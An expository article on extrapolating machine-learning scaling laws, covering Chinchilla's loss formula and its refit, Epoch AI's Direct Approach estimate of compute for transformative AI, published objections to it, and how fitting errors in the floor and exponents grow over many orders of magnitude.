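# Extrapolating machine-learning scaling laws far beyond their measured range

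## What scaling laws measure and how far they are stretched

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that relates a trained model's error to the resources used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models, record how the error falls as the models, the training data and the computing power grow, and fit a curve to the results. Developers can then use the curve to predict the error of an expensive model before training it. Some forecasters extend the same curves much further to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

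Scaling curves are older than language models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces them to work by Cortes and colleagues in the early 1990s and by Hestness and colleagues in 2017, who studied how models improve with more data. Attention moved to model size and computing power once text from the web became plentiful. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that the error of language models falls smoothly as scale increases over many factors of ten. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) popularized the formula that most later work uses, and disagreed with the 2020 paper about how to divide a computing budget between model size and data.

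### Loss and compute

The error in these laws is the cross-entropy loss. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surprisal of the token that does come next is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is the average surprisal over a body of real text, so lower is better. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half, the surprisal is 0.69 nats. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that gave each token the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the true tokens is about 14 percent.

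Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues estimate it from N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D, the number of training tokens. Running the model forward over one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or roughly 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, so training takes about 6N operations per token and 6ND in total. This estimate leaves out a smaller term that depends on the length of the context. To test their scaling law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Numbers this large are easiest to compare by orders of magnitude, or factors of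 ten.

### Power laws and the floor

A quantity y follows a power law in x when y = K·x^(−γ) for some constants K and γ. Multiplying x by ten always shrinks y by the same factor, whatever the starting value of x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log K − γ·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope −γ on a log-log plot, where each step along either axis is a factor of ten.

Loss needs one correction first. Real text is partly unpredictable, and no model, however large, can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The fitted curve therefore approaches a value above zero, the irreducible loss or floor, written E. What scaling can remove is only the rest, the reducible loss L − E, and this is the quantity that follows the power law:

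L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ), so that log(L − E) = log K − γ·log C.

If E is not subtracted from L before taking logs, the line bends, flattening as the loss nears the floor. Over a limited range the bend can be too slight to notice. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law with no floor and an exponent of 0.050, so ten times the compute multiplies the whole loss by 0.89. They saw no deviation at the upper end, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Because their exponent describes the whole loss, it can't be compared directly with an exponent for the reducible part. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes the floor in its definition of a scaling law. It also treats the law as a local description of the data, because the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

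### Model size and data in one formula

Compute goes into two things, a bigger model and more text, and Hoffmann and colleagues gave each its own term:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor and should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The term A/N^α is the penalty for finite model size, because even a perfectly trained model with N parameters has a higher loss than the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the penalty for stopping after a finite number of training steps on a finite sample of text. The constants A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

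In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from one of Hoffmann's plots and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Their E and β differ clearly from the original values, and Hoffmann's team later confirmed that its own fitting procedure had stopped too early. With the refitted values, doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by about 21 percent. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.081 nats and a data penalty of 0.075, on top of a floor of 1.817. On this fit, the floor makes up more than nine tenths of the model's loss, and scaling cannot reduce it.

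The formula adds the two penalties, which assumes that extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. This may be too simple. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), which fits laws for a family of European language models, found that the effects of size and data partly depend on each other. A formula that includes this interaction had substantially lower error when predicting a larger, held-out model. The additive form is still the usual starting point, and the estimates for transformative AI discussed below depend on it.

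### From two variables to one

To get from L(N, D) to a curve in compute alone, suppose that a developer has C FLOP to spend. Because C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D = C/(6N). A larger model lowers the size penalty and raises the data penalty, since fewer tokens now fit into the budget. The loss is lowest where a small percentage change in N moves the two penalties by equal and opposite amounts, which happens when

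α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives the compute-optimal sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues state:

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = G^(−1)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

Now put these back into the formula. In the size penalty, N_opt carries C to the power β/(α+β), and raising that to the power −α gives C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data penalty produces the same power of C. Since both penalties fall at one rate, they merge into a single term:

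L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β) and K = 6^γ·(A·G^(−α) + B·G^β).

The exponent γ is smaller than either α or β because each increase in compute is split between parameters and tokens. If α and β were equal, γ would be half of either. The refitted constants give γ ≈ 0.178 and K ≈ 2,700, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. The table below evaluates that curve at hundredfold steps in compute. The reducible loss shrinks by the same ratio at every step, which produces the straight line, while the ratio for the whole loss approaches one, which produces the bent line.

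| Compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats) | Ratio to row above | Reducible loss (nats) | Ratio to row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.49 | | 1.673 | |
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 0.73 | 0.736 | 0.44 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 0.84 | 0.324 | 0.44 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 0.92 | 0.143 | 0.44 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 0.96 | 0.063 | 0.44 |

### The ranges that researchers have measured

The set of smaller runs used to fit a scaling law is called its scaling ladder. Building one takes more work than the small models suggest, because the law describes the best loss attainable at each scale, and finding it requires trying many settings of the learning rate and other training options. Lourie and colleagues fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters using progressively larger searches. No law was visible with 4 or 16 configurations per scale. It appeared at 64 but was imprecise, and it became accurate only at 256. If the results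 on a ladder don't follow a smooth trend, the cause can therefore be poor tuning as easily as a real change in how models scale.

Kaplan's models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the trend in compute held over eight orders of magnitude. At the paper's standard training length, about 131 billion tokens, the largest model would have taken roughly 10²¹ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Many of these runs used one of nine fixed compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. This range covers only 2.7 orders of magnitude, but the model sizes are closer to those of useful models. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) tests its formulas on five published collections of language-model runs, including Hoffmann's.

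Several ladders from 2026 cover smaller scales, because they are meant to save money on large runs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and checks it on models of up to 600 million. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the method to models of particle-physics data, fitting at budgets of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and checking at up to 113 times that.

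The extrapolation factor is the compute at which someone makes a prediction divided by the largest compute in the fit. For Chinchilla, it was about 190, the ratio of the model's 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP budget to the largest of Hoffmann's nine compute budgets. Chinchilla had the same budget as Gopher, an earlier and larger model.

Some individual models have been trained with far more compute than any of these ladders covers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the run behind GPT-6 Astra as the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.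 The run's total FLOP also depends on how long the GPUs ran and how fully they were used, but given the rate of growth and the size of this run, Grok 4 may well no longer be the largest.

These models do not extend the measured range for the purpose of fitting a scaling law, even though their budgets reach more than five orders of magnitude above Hoffmann's largest. On a ladder, researchers keep the data and general recipe fixed so that differences in loss come from scale. Frontier models differ from one another in their text, design and tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the constants of their laws depend on the vocabulary and tokenization.

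Even the training compute of the large models is often an estimate. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred the compute of some language models from their benchmark scores. Such an estimate cannot serve as independent evidence that performance follows compute. A large model tests a scaling law properly when its developer has fitted the law to a series of smaller models trained with the same recipe and made the prediction from that fit, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they chose Chinchilla's size.

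### The range that forecasts use

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) use Hoffmann's constants to plot loss against compute from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴⁵ FLOP. They convert loss into k-performance, the average number of tokens a judge needs to tell a model's output from a human's. They then estimate how much compute a model would need to produce a long text that a skilled judge couldn't tell from a human's. They give ranges for the length of the text and for how far the judge falls short of an ideal one, and the middle of both ranges corresponds to about 10³⁵ FLOP. They call the exercise highly speculative, treat its results as a soft upper bound, and acknowledge that it assumes the law holds over many more orders of magnitude.

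| Source | Range of the fitted ladder | Farthest point beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 768 to 1.5 billion parameters; up to about 10²¹ FLOP | |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 million to 16 billion parameters; fixed budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | Chinchilla, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP |
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | Models below 1.7 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
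| *Predict before you train* | Up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | About 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | 14 and 30 million parameters | 600 million parameters |
| Lourie and colleagues | 4 to 34 million parameters | 268 million parameters |
| Epoch AI, on Grok 4 | No ladder; a single model | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Hoffmann's constants | Plotted to 10⁴⁵ FLOP; middle of the assumptions near 10³⁵ |

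Extrapolating from the top of Hoffmann's fixed budgets to 10³⁵ FLOP means multiplying compute by about 3 × 10¹³. That is 13.5 orders of magnitude, five times the span of the budgets themselves. The tests at Chinchilla's scale and in particle physics each covered a little over two orders of magnitude. Even measured from Grok 4, the distance is more than eight orders of magnitude. The loss changes little over this range. With Hoffmann's constants, the reducible loss falls from about 0.5 nats at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to about 0.004 nats at 10³⁵, so the forecast depends on the curve keeping its shape down to thousandths of a nat.

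## How an extrapolated loss becomes a compute requirement

The figure of about 10³⁵ FLOP comes from Epoch AI's Direct Approach. Barnett and Besiroglu base this method on an assumption that also underlies Turing's imitation game: a machine is at least as competent as a skilled human if nobody can tell their behavior apart. For example, a model that writes long, new code bases indistinguishable from those on GitHub, including in whether they compile, has in some functional sense learned to program. The method sets how much text the model must produce before an expert judge notices the difference, finds the loss that corresponds to this length, and uses the scaling law to calculate the compute needed to reach that loss.

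### Loss as evidence per token

If human text has the distribution p and a model assigns the probabilities m, the cross-entropy loss splits exactly into two parts:

L = H(p) + KL(p‖m).

The entropy H(p) is the loss of a predictor whose probabilities equal p. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/m) over human text, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose that at some point in a text, human writers use each of two words half the time, while the model gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. The divergence at that point is ½·log(0.5/0.6) + ½·log(0.5/0.4), or 0.020 nats.

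Barnett and Besiroglu take the fitted floor E to be the entropy H(p), an assumption that is only as reliable as the estimate of E. The reducible loss Δ = L − E is then the KL divergence. This means that a reader who knows both distributions gains an average of Δ nats of evidence from each token of human text about whether a human or the model wrote it.

### How long a judge must read

Barnett and Besiroglu convert evidence per token into a length of text with the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald described in 1945. An ideal judge starts with even odds between human and model. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of that token's two probabilities, which adds log(p/m) to the log odds. The judge stops reading when the log odds reach ±log(q/(1−q)), where q is the required confidence. At 90 percent confidence, the thresholds are ±log 9, or about ±2.20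 nats.

By Wald's identity, the expected total at the stopping point equals the expected number of tokens times the average evidence per token. Assume that the total ends almost exactly on a threshold. The judge is then right with probability q and wrong with probability 1−q, so the size of the expected total is (2q−1)·log(q/(1−q)). At 90 percent this comes to 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats, and the average number of tokens is

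k = 1.76/Δ.

If every token carried the 60/40 error described above, an ideal judge would need about 86 tokens.

This derivation treats the tokens as independent, which they aren't. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore model language as a stationary ergodic process, meaning that its statistics do not drift and that one long enough sample reveals the whole distribution. The Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem then implies that the average evidence per token approaches a constant in long texts, so the same formula applies. They accept that real language is neither stationary nor ergodic, because a word can depend on others arbitrarily far back, and they use the assumption as an approximation.

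Human judges do much worse than the ideal one. The method allows for this with a slowdown factor s, which divides the weight of the evidence:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(Bayes factor)/s.

A judge with s = 1 is ideal. The same factor also describes a judge who notices only a fraction 1/s of the evidence but handles that fraction perfectly. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the two descriptions as equivalent in expectation, since both judges need s times as many tokens. The k-performance of a model, the number of tokens a judge needs on average, is therefore

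k = 1.76·s/Δ.

Their example uses chess moves in place of tokens. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from a human grandmaster, and nearly all games end sooner, the program probably plays at about grandmaster level or better.

For a language model trained at Chinchilla's compute budget, the compute-optimal curve with Hoffmann's constants gives Δ = 0.225 nats. An ideal judge would need about 8 tokens to identify the model, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 420, which is less than a page of text.

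### The sensitivity rule

The compute-optimal curve from the previous section is Δ = K·C^(−γ). Solving for compute and then putting in Δ = 1.76·s/k gives

C = (K/Δ)^(1/γ) = (K·k/(1.76·s))^(1/γ).

The floor E no longer appears, although its fitted value still affects K and γ. Required compute is proportional to Δ^(−1/γ), so it rises steeply as the reducible loss Δ falls when γ is small. Hoffmann's constants give γ ≈ 0.155 and 1/γ ≈ 6.46, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^6.46, or about 88, times as much compute, and lowering it by a tenth takes nearly twice as much. With the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, 1/γ is 5.61 and halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute.

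The required compute also grows as the same power of the text's length, k. A tenfold increase in k multiplies the compute by 2.9 million with Hoffmann's constants and by about 400,000 with the refit. Conversely, ten times the compute lengthens the text a model can pass off as human by only 43 percent, or 51 percent with the refit.

Raising the judge's confidence level from 90 to 99 percent changes the 1.76 in the formula to 4.50, which lowers the required compute by a factor of about 430. A judge who needs more certainty reads for longer before reaching a verdict, so a worse model can last for the same number of tokens.

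### The elicited inputs

Nobody has measured the slowdown s for trained judges of text, and no experiment has shown how large k must be for AI to be transformative. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore asked members of the Epoch team for estimates, averaged them, and fitted lognormal distributions. The 15th and 85th percentiles are 9.85 and 289 for s, and 3,129 and 141,714 tokens for k. In a later post, Epoch AI explains that it used scientific papers as the reference point for k because a system that produces work like that of real scientists is a strong candidate for transforming the economy. It estimates that the average paper is 5,600 tokens long.

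Raised to the power 6.46, the slowdown range alone covers 9.5 orders of magnitude of compute, and the range for k covers 10.7. If the two inputs are independent, the 15th to 85th percentile range for the compute requirement runs from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴² FLOP. About 8 percent of the distribution lies below 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used in the largest training run at the time, although transformative AI had not arrived.

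Barnett and Besiroglu correct for this by supposing that transformative AI arrives at random between training runs, at a rate that follows a power law in the compute used, and updating the distribution on the runs that had failed to produce it. This shifts probability smoothly toward higher compute requirements. Simply cutting the distribution off at 10²⁵ FLOP would make the probability density jump from zero to its full height there, even though a failed run at 10²⁵ FLOP is also evidence against values slightly above it.

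Barnett and Besiroglu call the result a soft upper bound. It is an upper bound because a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a human, just as a program can be superb at Go while playing in a way no human would. Copying human text closely enough to fool an expert may be a roundabout way to automate research, and developers may find one that needs less compute. The bound is soft because it holds only if the inputs and the scaling law do. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that the calculation assumes that the law holds so far out and that the form of Hoffmann's formula and its exact constants are right, and that those constants apply only to the models and data used to derive them. They regard the right value of k as perhaps an even larger uncertainty.

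### One target, two fits

At 90 percent confidence, the medians of the two elicited distributions, a slowdown of about 53 and a k of about 21,000 tokens, give a target of Δ = 1.76 × 53/21,000, or about 0.0045 nats. Telling human text from the model's would then be as hard per token as telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 54.7 percent of the time would be per flip.

Hoffmann's unrounded constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the paper's source files, give K ≈ 1,075 and a requirement of 5.8 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The refit gives K ≈ 2,700 and 2.8 × 10³² FLOP, about 200 times less. Both sets of constants describe the same family of training runs, and they differ mainly because Hoffmann's fitting procedure stopped too early. At 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the largest of Hoffmann's fixed budgets, the two curves predict total losses of 2.20 and 2.22 nats, so almost all of the disagreement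 about the requirement arises beyond the data.

Using the rounded exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, 0.34 and 0.28, also nearly doubles the first answer, to 1.1 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

| Slowdown | k (tokens) | Target Δ (nats) | Hoffmann's constants (FLOP) | Refit (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 3,129 | 0.030 | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 41 |
| 289 | 21,000 | 0.024 | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 50 |
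| 53 | 5,600 | 0.017 | 1.1 × 10³¹ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 68 |
| 53 | 21,000 | 0.0045 | 5.8 × 10³⁴ | 2.8 × 10³² | 210 |
| 9.85 | 21,000 | 0.00082 | 3.2 × 10³⁹ | 3.6 × 10³⁶ | 880 |
| 53 | 141,714 | 0.00066 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁰ | 1.2 × 10³⁷ | 1,050 |
| 1 (ideal judge) | 21,000 | 0.000083 | 8.2 × 10⁴⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁴² | 6,100 |

The compute requirements from the two fits differ more as the target shrinks, from a factor of 41 at the top of the table to several thousand for an ideal judge. Replacing the median k with the length of one average paper lowers the requirement by a factor of more than 1,000 on either fit.

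A similar gap appears when the inputs vary over their full distributions. In *Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, ran Epoch's published notebook with each set of constants. Correcting an error in the fit lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, to the nearest order of magnitude, and moved the median arrival date from 2054 to 2044.

Estimates that start from biology also depend on fitted exponents. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) bases the size of a transformative model on the computing power of the human brain, then uses a measured power law to estimate how much data a model of that size needs. The median compute requirement ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback.

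### The interactive model

Epoch AI later built the Direct Approach into an interactive forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. The forecast uses nearly the same inputs for the judge and the text as before, with a median slowdown of 53.1 and an 80 percent interval for k of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The output is in effective FLOP, the compute that 2023 algorithms would need. With Hoffmann's constants held fixed, these inputs imply a median near 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP and an 80 percent interval from about 10²⁶ to 10⁴⁴, before any correction for the fact that transformative AI does not yet exist.

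The model also accounts for uncertainty in the scaling law's constants by drawing α and β from normal distributions centered on 0.34 and 0.28, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the worked example, changing β alone by one standard deviation moves the requirement from 10³⁵ to 10³² or 10³⁹ FLOP. This probably overstates the spread, because a curve fitted to real losses would offset a change in β with a change in B, and separate draws leave out that link.

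Epoch AI then updates the distribution on earlier training runs, much as in the original paper, and adjusts the upper bound to bring it closer to a central estimate. The second adjustment shrinks the whole distribution toward 10²⁵ FLOP by a factor of 5/7 on a logarithmic scale. This lowers the median from nearly 10³⁵ to about 10³² FLOP and the top of the 80 percent interval from 10⁴⁴ to about 10³⁸. Epoch AI's reason is that the bound is unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude if models that predict text token by token remain the dominant approach. The factor of 5/7 is not based on a measurement, yet it changes the median by almost three orders of magnitude, more than the switch from Hoffmann's constants to the refit.

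Epoch AI estimates dates by comparing the compute requirement with projected growth in spending, hardware and algorithms. The default settings give a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI presents these figures as the output of an extrapolation and says readers should not take them as its authors' overall views.

Changing the model's settings shifts its predicted dates less than its compute requirements, because the model assumes that effective compute grows exponentially. Convergence Analysis tried several settings when the model's median was 2033. Raising the range for k tenfold moved the median to 2057, and assuming that judges are only two to five times slower than ideal moved it to 2076. Changes in the other direction had little effect, because the model already excluded most low compute requirements.

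Outside forecasters have done little to scrutinize the compute requirement. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the model's inputs with predictions from a 2022 tournament on existential risk, and found that none of the tournament's questions covered the requirement. When they entered the tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into the model, it gave a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070 using the forecasts of superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 65 percent using those of experts. Asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75 percent and the experts 16 percent. The direct question defined transformative AI by a year of more than 15 percent growth in the world economy, so the difference reflects doubts about both the scaling argument and how quickly an economy can respond.

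### Objections to the method

In *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere called the paper's approach elegant and recommended publication, but questioned several of its assumptions. One is that the judge's certainty ends up close to the threshold. That assumption fails if a model's output is nearly indistinguishable from a human's most of the time but occasionally has an obvious flaw, like the misshapen hands in some AI images.

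The error from this assumption can be large when combined with the slowdown factor, although Sempere expects it to be small. The training loss averages over human text, in which the model's worst mistakes never occur, so it barely reflects them. For example, a model could be perfect except that it puts 0.45 percent of its probability on nonsense at every token. Its reducible loss would be 0.0045 nats, which meets the target in the worked example. But its generated text would contain nonsense about once every 220 tokens, and an ordinary reader would spot it at once, long before the predicted 21,000 tokens. Real errors are subtler than this, and developers can block very unlikely tokens when a model generates text. But to the extent that the remaining errors are conspicuous, the compute in the table is too low to be an upper bound.

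Sempere points out that judges who know they update too slowly could correct for it, and suggests that humans more plausibly make mistakes by counting some evidence toward the wrong side. The first objection is weaker if judges are slow because they notice only part of the evidence, since they can't correct for clues they never saw. But tools could find those clues, and Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time. With a good enough statistical detector, the slowdown factor s would approach 1, where the requirement is above 10⁴² FLOP on either fit.

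Hoffmann's loss is an average over general text, but the threshold concerns scientific papers. Suppose papers make up 1 percent of the text and the model's reducible loss on them is ten times its average. Papers then contribute only a tenth of the total, so the model can meet the target overall while a judge of its papers needs about 2,100 tokens instead of 21,000. According to Convergence Analysis, Epoch sees no reason why the relationship should not extend to scientific text. If it does, the curve would have the same shape, but somebody would still have to measure its constants on scientific text. Barnett and Besiroglu propose combining their method with scaling laws for economically valuable tasks, but their published estimate uses the general law. It is a separate question whether a low loss on papers would bring the ability to do research.

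Sempere also wonders whether papers containing new discoveries fit the ergodic assumption, since a model's training data cannot include texts that nobody has written yet. He finds the assumption respectable as long as readers treat the result as conditional on it. He takes the same view of the scaling law, which has four adjustable constants besides the floor and a formula that researchers chose. He expects most of the uncertainty to come from whether the law will continue to hold, but thinks a forecast that assumes it will is still worth having.

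Barnett and Besiroglu propose experiments to address the uncertainty about judges and text length. In one, volunteers would reveal a text word by word and signal when they were 90 percent sure whether a human or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and accurate confidence. Comparing their reading lengths with those of an ideal judge would give the slowdown factor and show whether it stays constant across models. In another, researchers would use the method to predict the compute needed for human-level tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then compare the predictions with what successful programs used. The paper reports no results from either experiment. Measuring the slowdown exactly would narrow the 15th to 85th percentile range of compute requirements from about 14 orders of magnitude to about 11, but it would not show which of the two fits to use.

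## How fitting errors grow with distance

Hoffmann's constants and the refit nearly agree at the top of the measured range, but their estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI differ about 200-fold. Such a gap can come from noise in the measured losses, constants that the data barely constrain, an optimizer that stops too soon, or badly tuned runs. Noise is the easiest of these to calculate and matters least.

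### A straight line with a known floor

Suppose that researchers know the floor E exactly and that the reducible loss follows one power law. With x = log₁₀ C and y = log₁₀(L − E), the runs scatter around a straight line, which ordinary least squares can find. At a new point x*, the standard error of the line's height is

SE(x*) = s·√(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx).

Here n is the number of runs, x̄ is the mean of their x values, Sxx is the sum of the squared deviations (x − x̄)², and s is the typical distance of a run from the line. The 1/n term comes from uncertainty about the line's average height, and the other term comes from uncertainty about its slope, which adds more error the farther the line extends. Well beyond the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude crossed.

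For five runs at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, x̄ = 20 and Sxx = 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. If s is 0.01, a typical run misses the line by 2.3 percent of its reducible loss. At 10³⁵ FLOP the standard error is then 0.01 × √(0.2 + 225/10), or about 0.048 in log₁₀ reducible loss. Dividing by the exponent γ converts this into orders of magnitude of compute. The refit's exponent of 0.178 gives 0.27 orders of magnitude and Hoffmann's 0.155 gives 0.31, so the standard error is a factor of about two in compute.

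Five runs also leave s uncertain, so a 95 percent interval has to extend 3.18 standard errors each way, or a factor of seven to ten in compute. That is still small for an extrapolation across 13 orders of magnitude, and much smaller than the 14 orders of magnitude that came from guesses about judges and text length. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, draw the same kind of widening band around a synthetic forecast, also assuming that the floor is fixed and the power law is true.

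### What an unknown floor adds

Researchers don't know the floor in advance, so they have to estimate it from the same runs as the slope. The table shows the straight-line fits that result when the five runs lie exactly on the refitted curve of Besiroglu and colleagues but the floor subtracted from them is slightly wrong. Their standard error for the floor is 0.03 nats, and the table covers up to two standard errors in each direction. The last column gives the compute needed to reach the reducible loss of about 0.0045 nats from the earlier worked example.

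| Assumed floor (nats) | Fitted exponent | Largest miss (log₁₀ reducible loss) | Compute requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.757 | 0.164 | 0.006 | 6 × 10³³ |
| 1.787 | 0.171 | 0.003 | 1.3 × 10³³ |
| 1.817 (true) | 0.178 | 0 | 2.8 × 10³² |
| 1.847 | 0.187 | 0.004 | 6 × 10³¹ |
| 1.877 | 0.196 | 0.009 | 1.2 × 10³¹ |

Every miss in the table is smaller than the 0.01 of noise assumed above, so we could not distinguish these floors using runs with that much noise. Yet the compute requirements span a factor of 500. If the floor is too high, every estimate of reducible loss is too low, and the relative error is largest for the biggest runs because they have the least reducible loss left. The fitted line is therefore too steep, and the forecast is too optimistic.

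More generally, the variance of a prediction is JᵀΣJ, where J lists how much the prediction changes with each constant and Σ is the covariance matrix of the fitted constants. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) uses this formula to put 95 percent intervals on extrapolated task performance. For the five runs, with the floor as a third unknown, the formula gives a standard error of 0.05 nats for the floor. The standard error of log₁₀ reducible loss at 10³⁵ FLOP rises from 0.048 to 0.24, and the error in compute grows from a factor of two to a factor of about 22.

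Hoffmann's full formula has five constants, and some sets of runs can hardly separate them. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N and both penalties depend on N alone. If the two exponents were also equal, the loss would be E + (A + B/20^α)/N^α, and no number of runs could separate A from B. With exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, separating them is almost as hard. Statisticians call such a problem ill-conditioned because large changes in the constants barely change the fitted values.

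*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that several widely used ladders have this weakness, which makes their predictions at other ratios of tokens to parameters unreliable. Adding a term for the interaction between size and data does not fix the problem, but training models at widely different ratios does. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) proves a related result for formulas that add three power laws in model size to a floor. When two of the exponents are equal, the equations for the constants no longer have a unique solution. The paper recommends covering a wider range of scales or using a simpler formula with fewer constants.

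A law can predict well over a short distance even when its constants are poorly known. *M3* (2026) fits Hoffmann's formula to a grid of 20 runs of models of financial market data. A fit to models of up to 366 million parameters predicted the losses of 1.27-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.53 percent. But the 90 percent interval for the size exponent, estimated from all 20 runs, is 0.28 to 0.49. Making the model ten times larger cuts the size penalty by 48 percent if the exponent is 0.28 and by 67 percent if it is 0.49.

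### Searching for the best fit

Most later work finds the five constants with Hoffmann's third method. It scores a set of constants by the Huber loss of each run's error z, the difference between the predicted and measured logarithms of the run's loss. The score is z²/2 when |z| is at most δ and δ(|z| − δ/2) when it is larger. With δ = 0.001, any error above roughly 0.1 percent counts in proportion to its size rather than its square, so a few bad runs cannot dominate the fit. L-BFGS starts from a guess and adjusts the constants to lower the average or total score until it stops improving. The method repeats this from each point on a grid, which has 4,500 points in Hoffmann's version, and keeps the best result.

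The search needs more than one starting point because the problem isn't convex, so a downhill path can get stuck above the lowest point. A high floor with a steep exponent can produce nearly the same curve as a low floor with a gentle one, so the good fits lie along a curved valley, and a straight line between two of them can leave it. The search can also stall on plateaus, where small changes to A or the exponent barely affect the score. For example, if it starts with a size exponent of 2, a model with 100 million parameters has a size penalty of almost zero for every starting value of A on the grid.

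*Skaling* (2026), which proposes a different formula for the loss, describes two more practical difficulties. Standard optimizers work poorly because the coefficients A and B are thousands of times larger than the exponents, and they tend to stop early because the surface is so flat. Fitting in logarithms helps with the difference in scale, and with it a carefully configured L-BFGS and a gradient-free search method reached equally good fits. With either method, the other constants can still shift to offset a change in the floor.

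### The Chinchilla replication

Hoffmann's fit went wrong during this search. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants systematically mispredicted the losses recovered from the plot, which are precise to about 0.01 nats. Rounding caused most of the visible misfit. Hoffmann's paper rounded the data exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13 percent for a run on 10¹¹ tokens.

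The unrounded constants still fitted significantly worse than the refit. Hoffmann's team had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it, which made the loss hundreds of times smaller. The optimizer stopped before reaching the minimum because the remaining improvements in the loss were below its stopping threshold.

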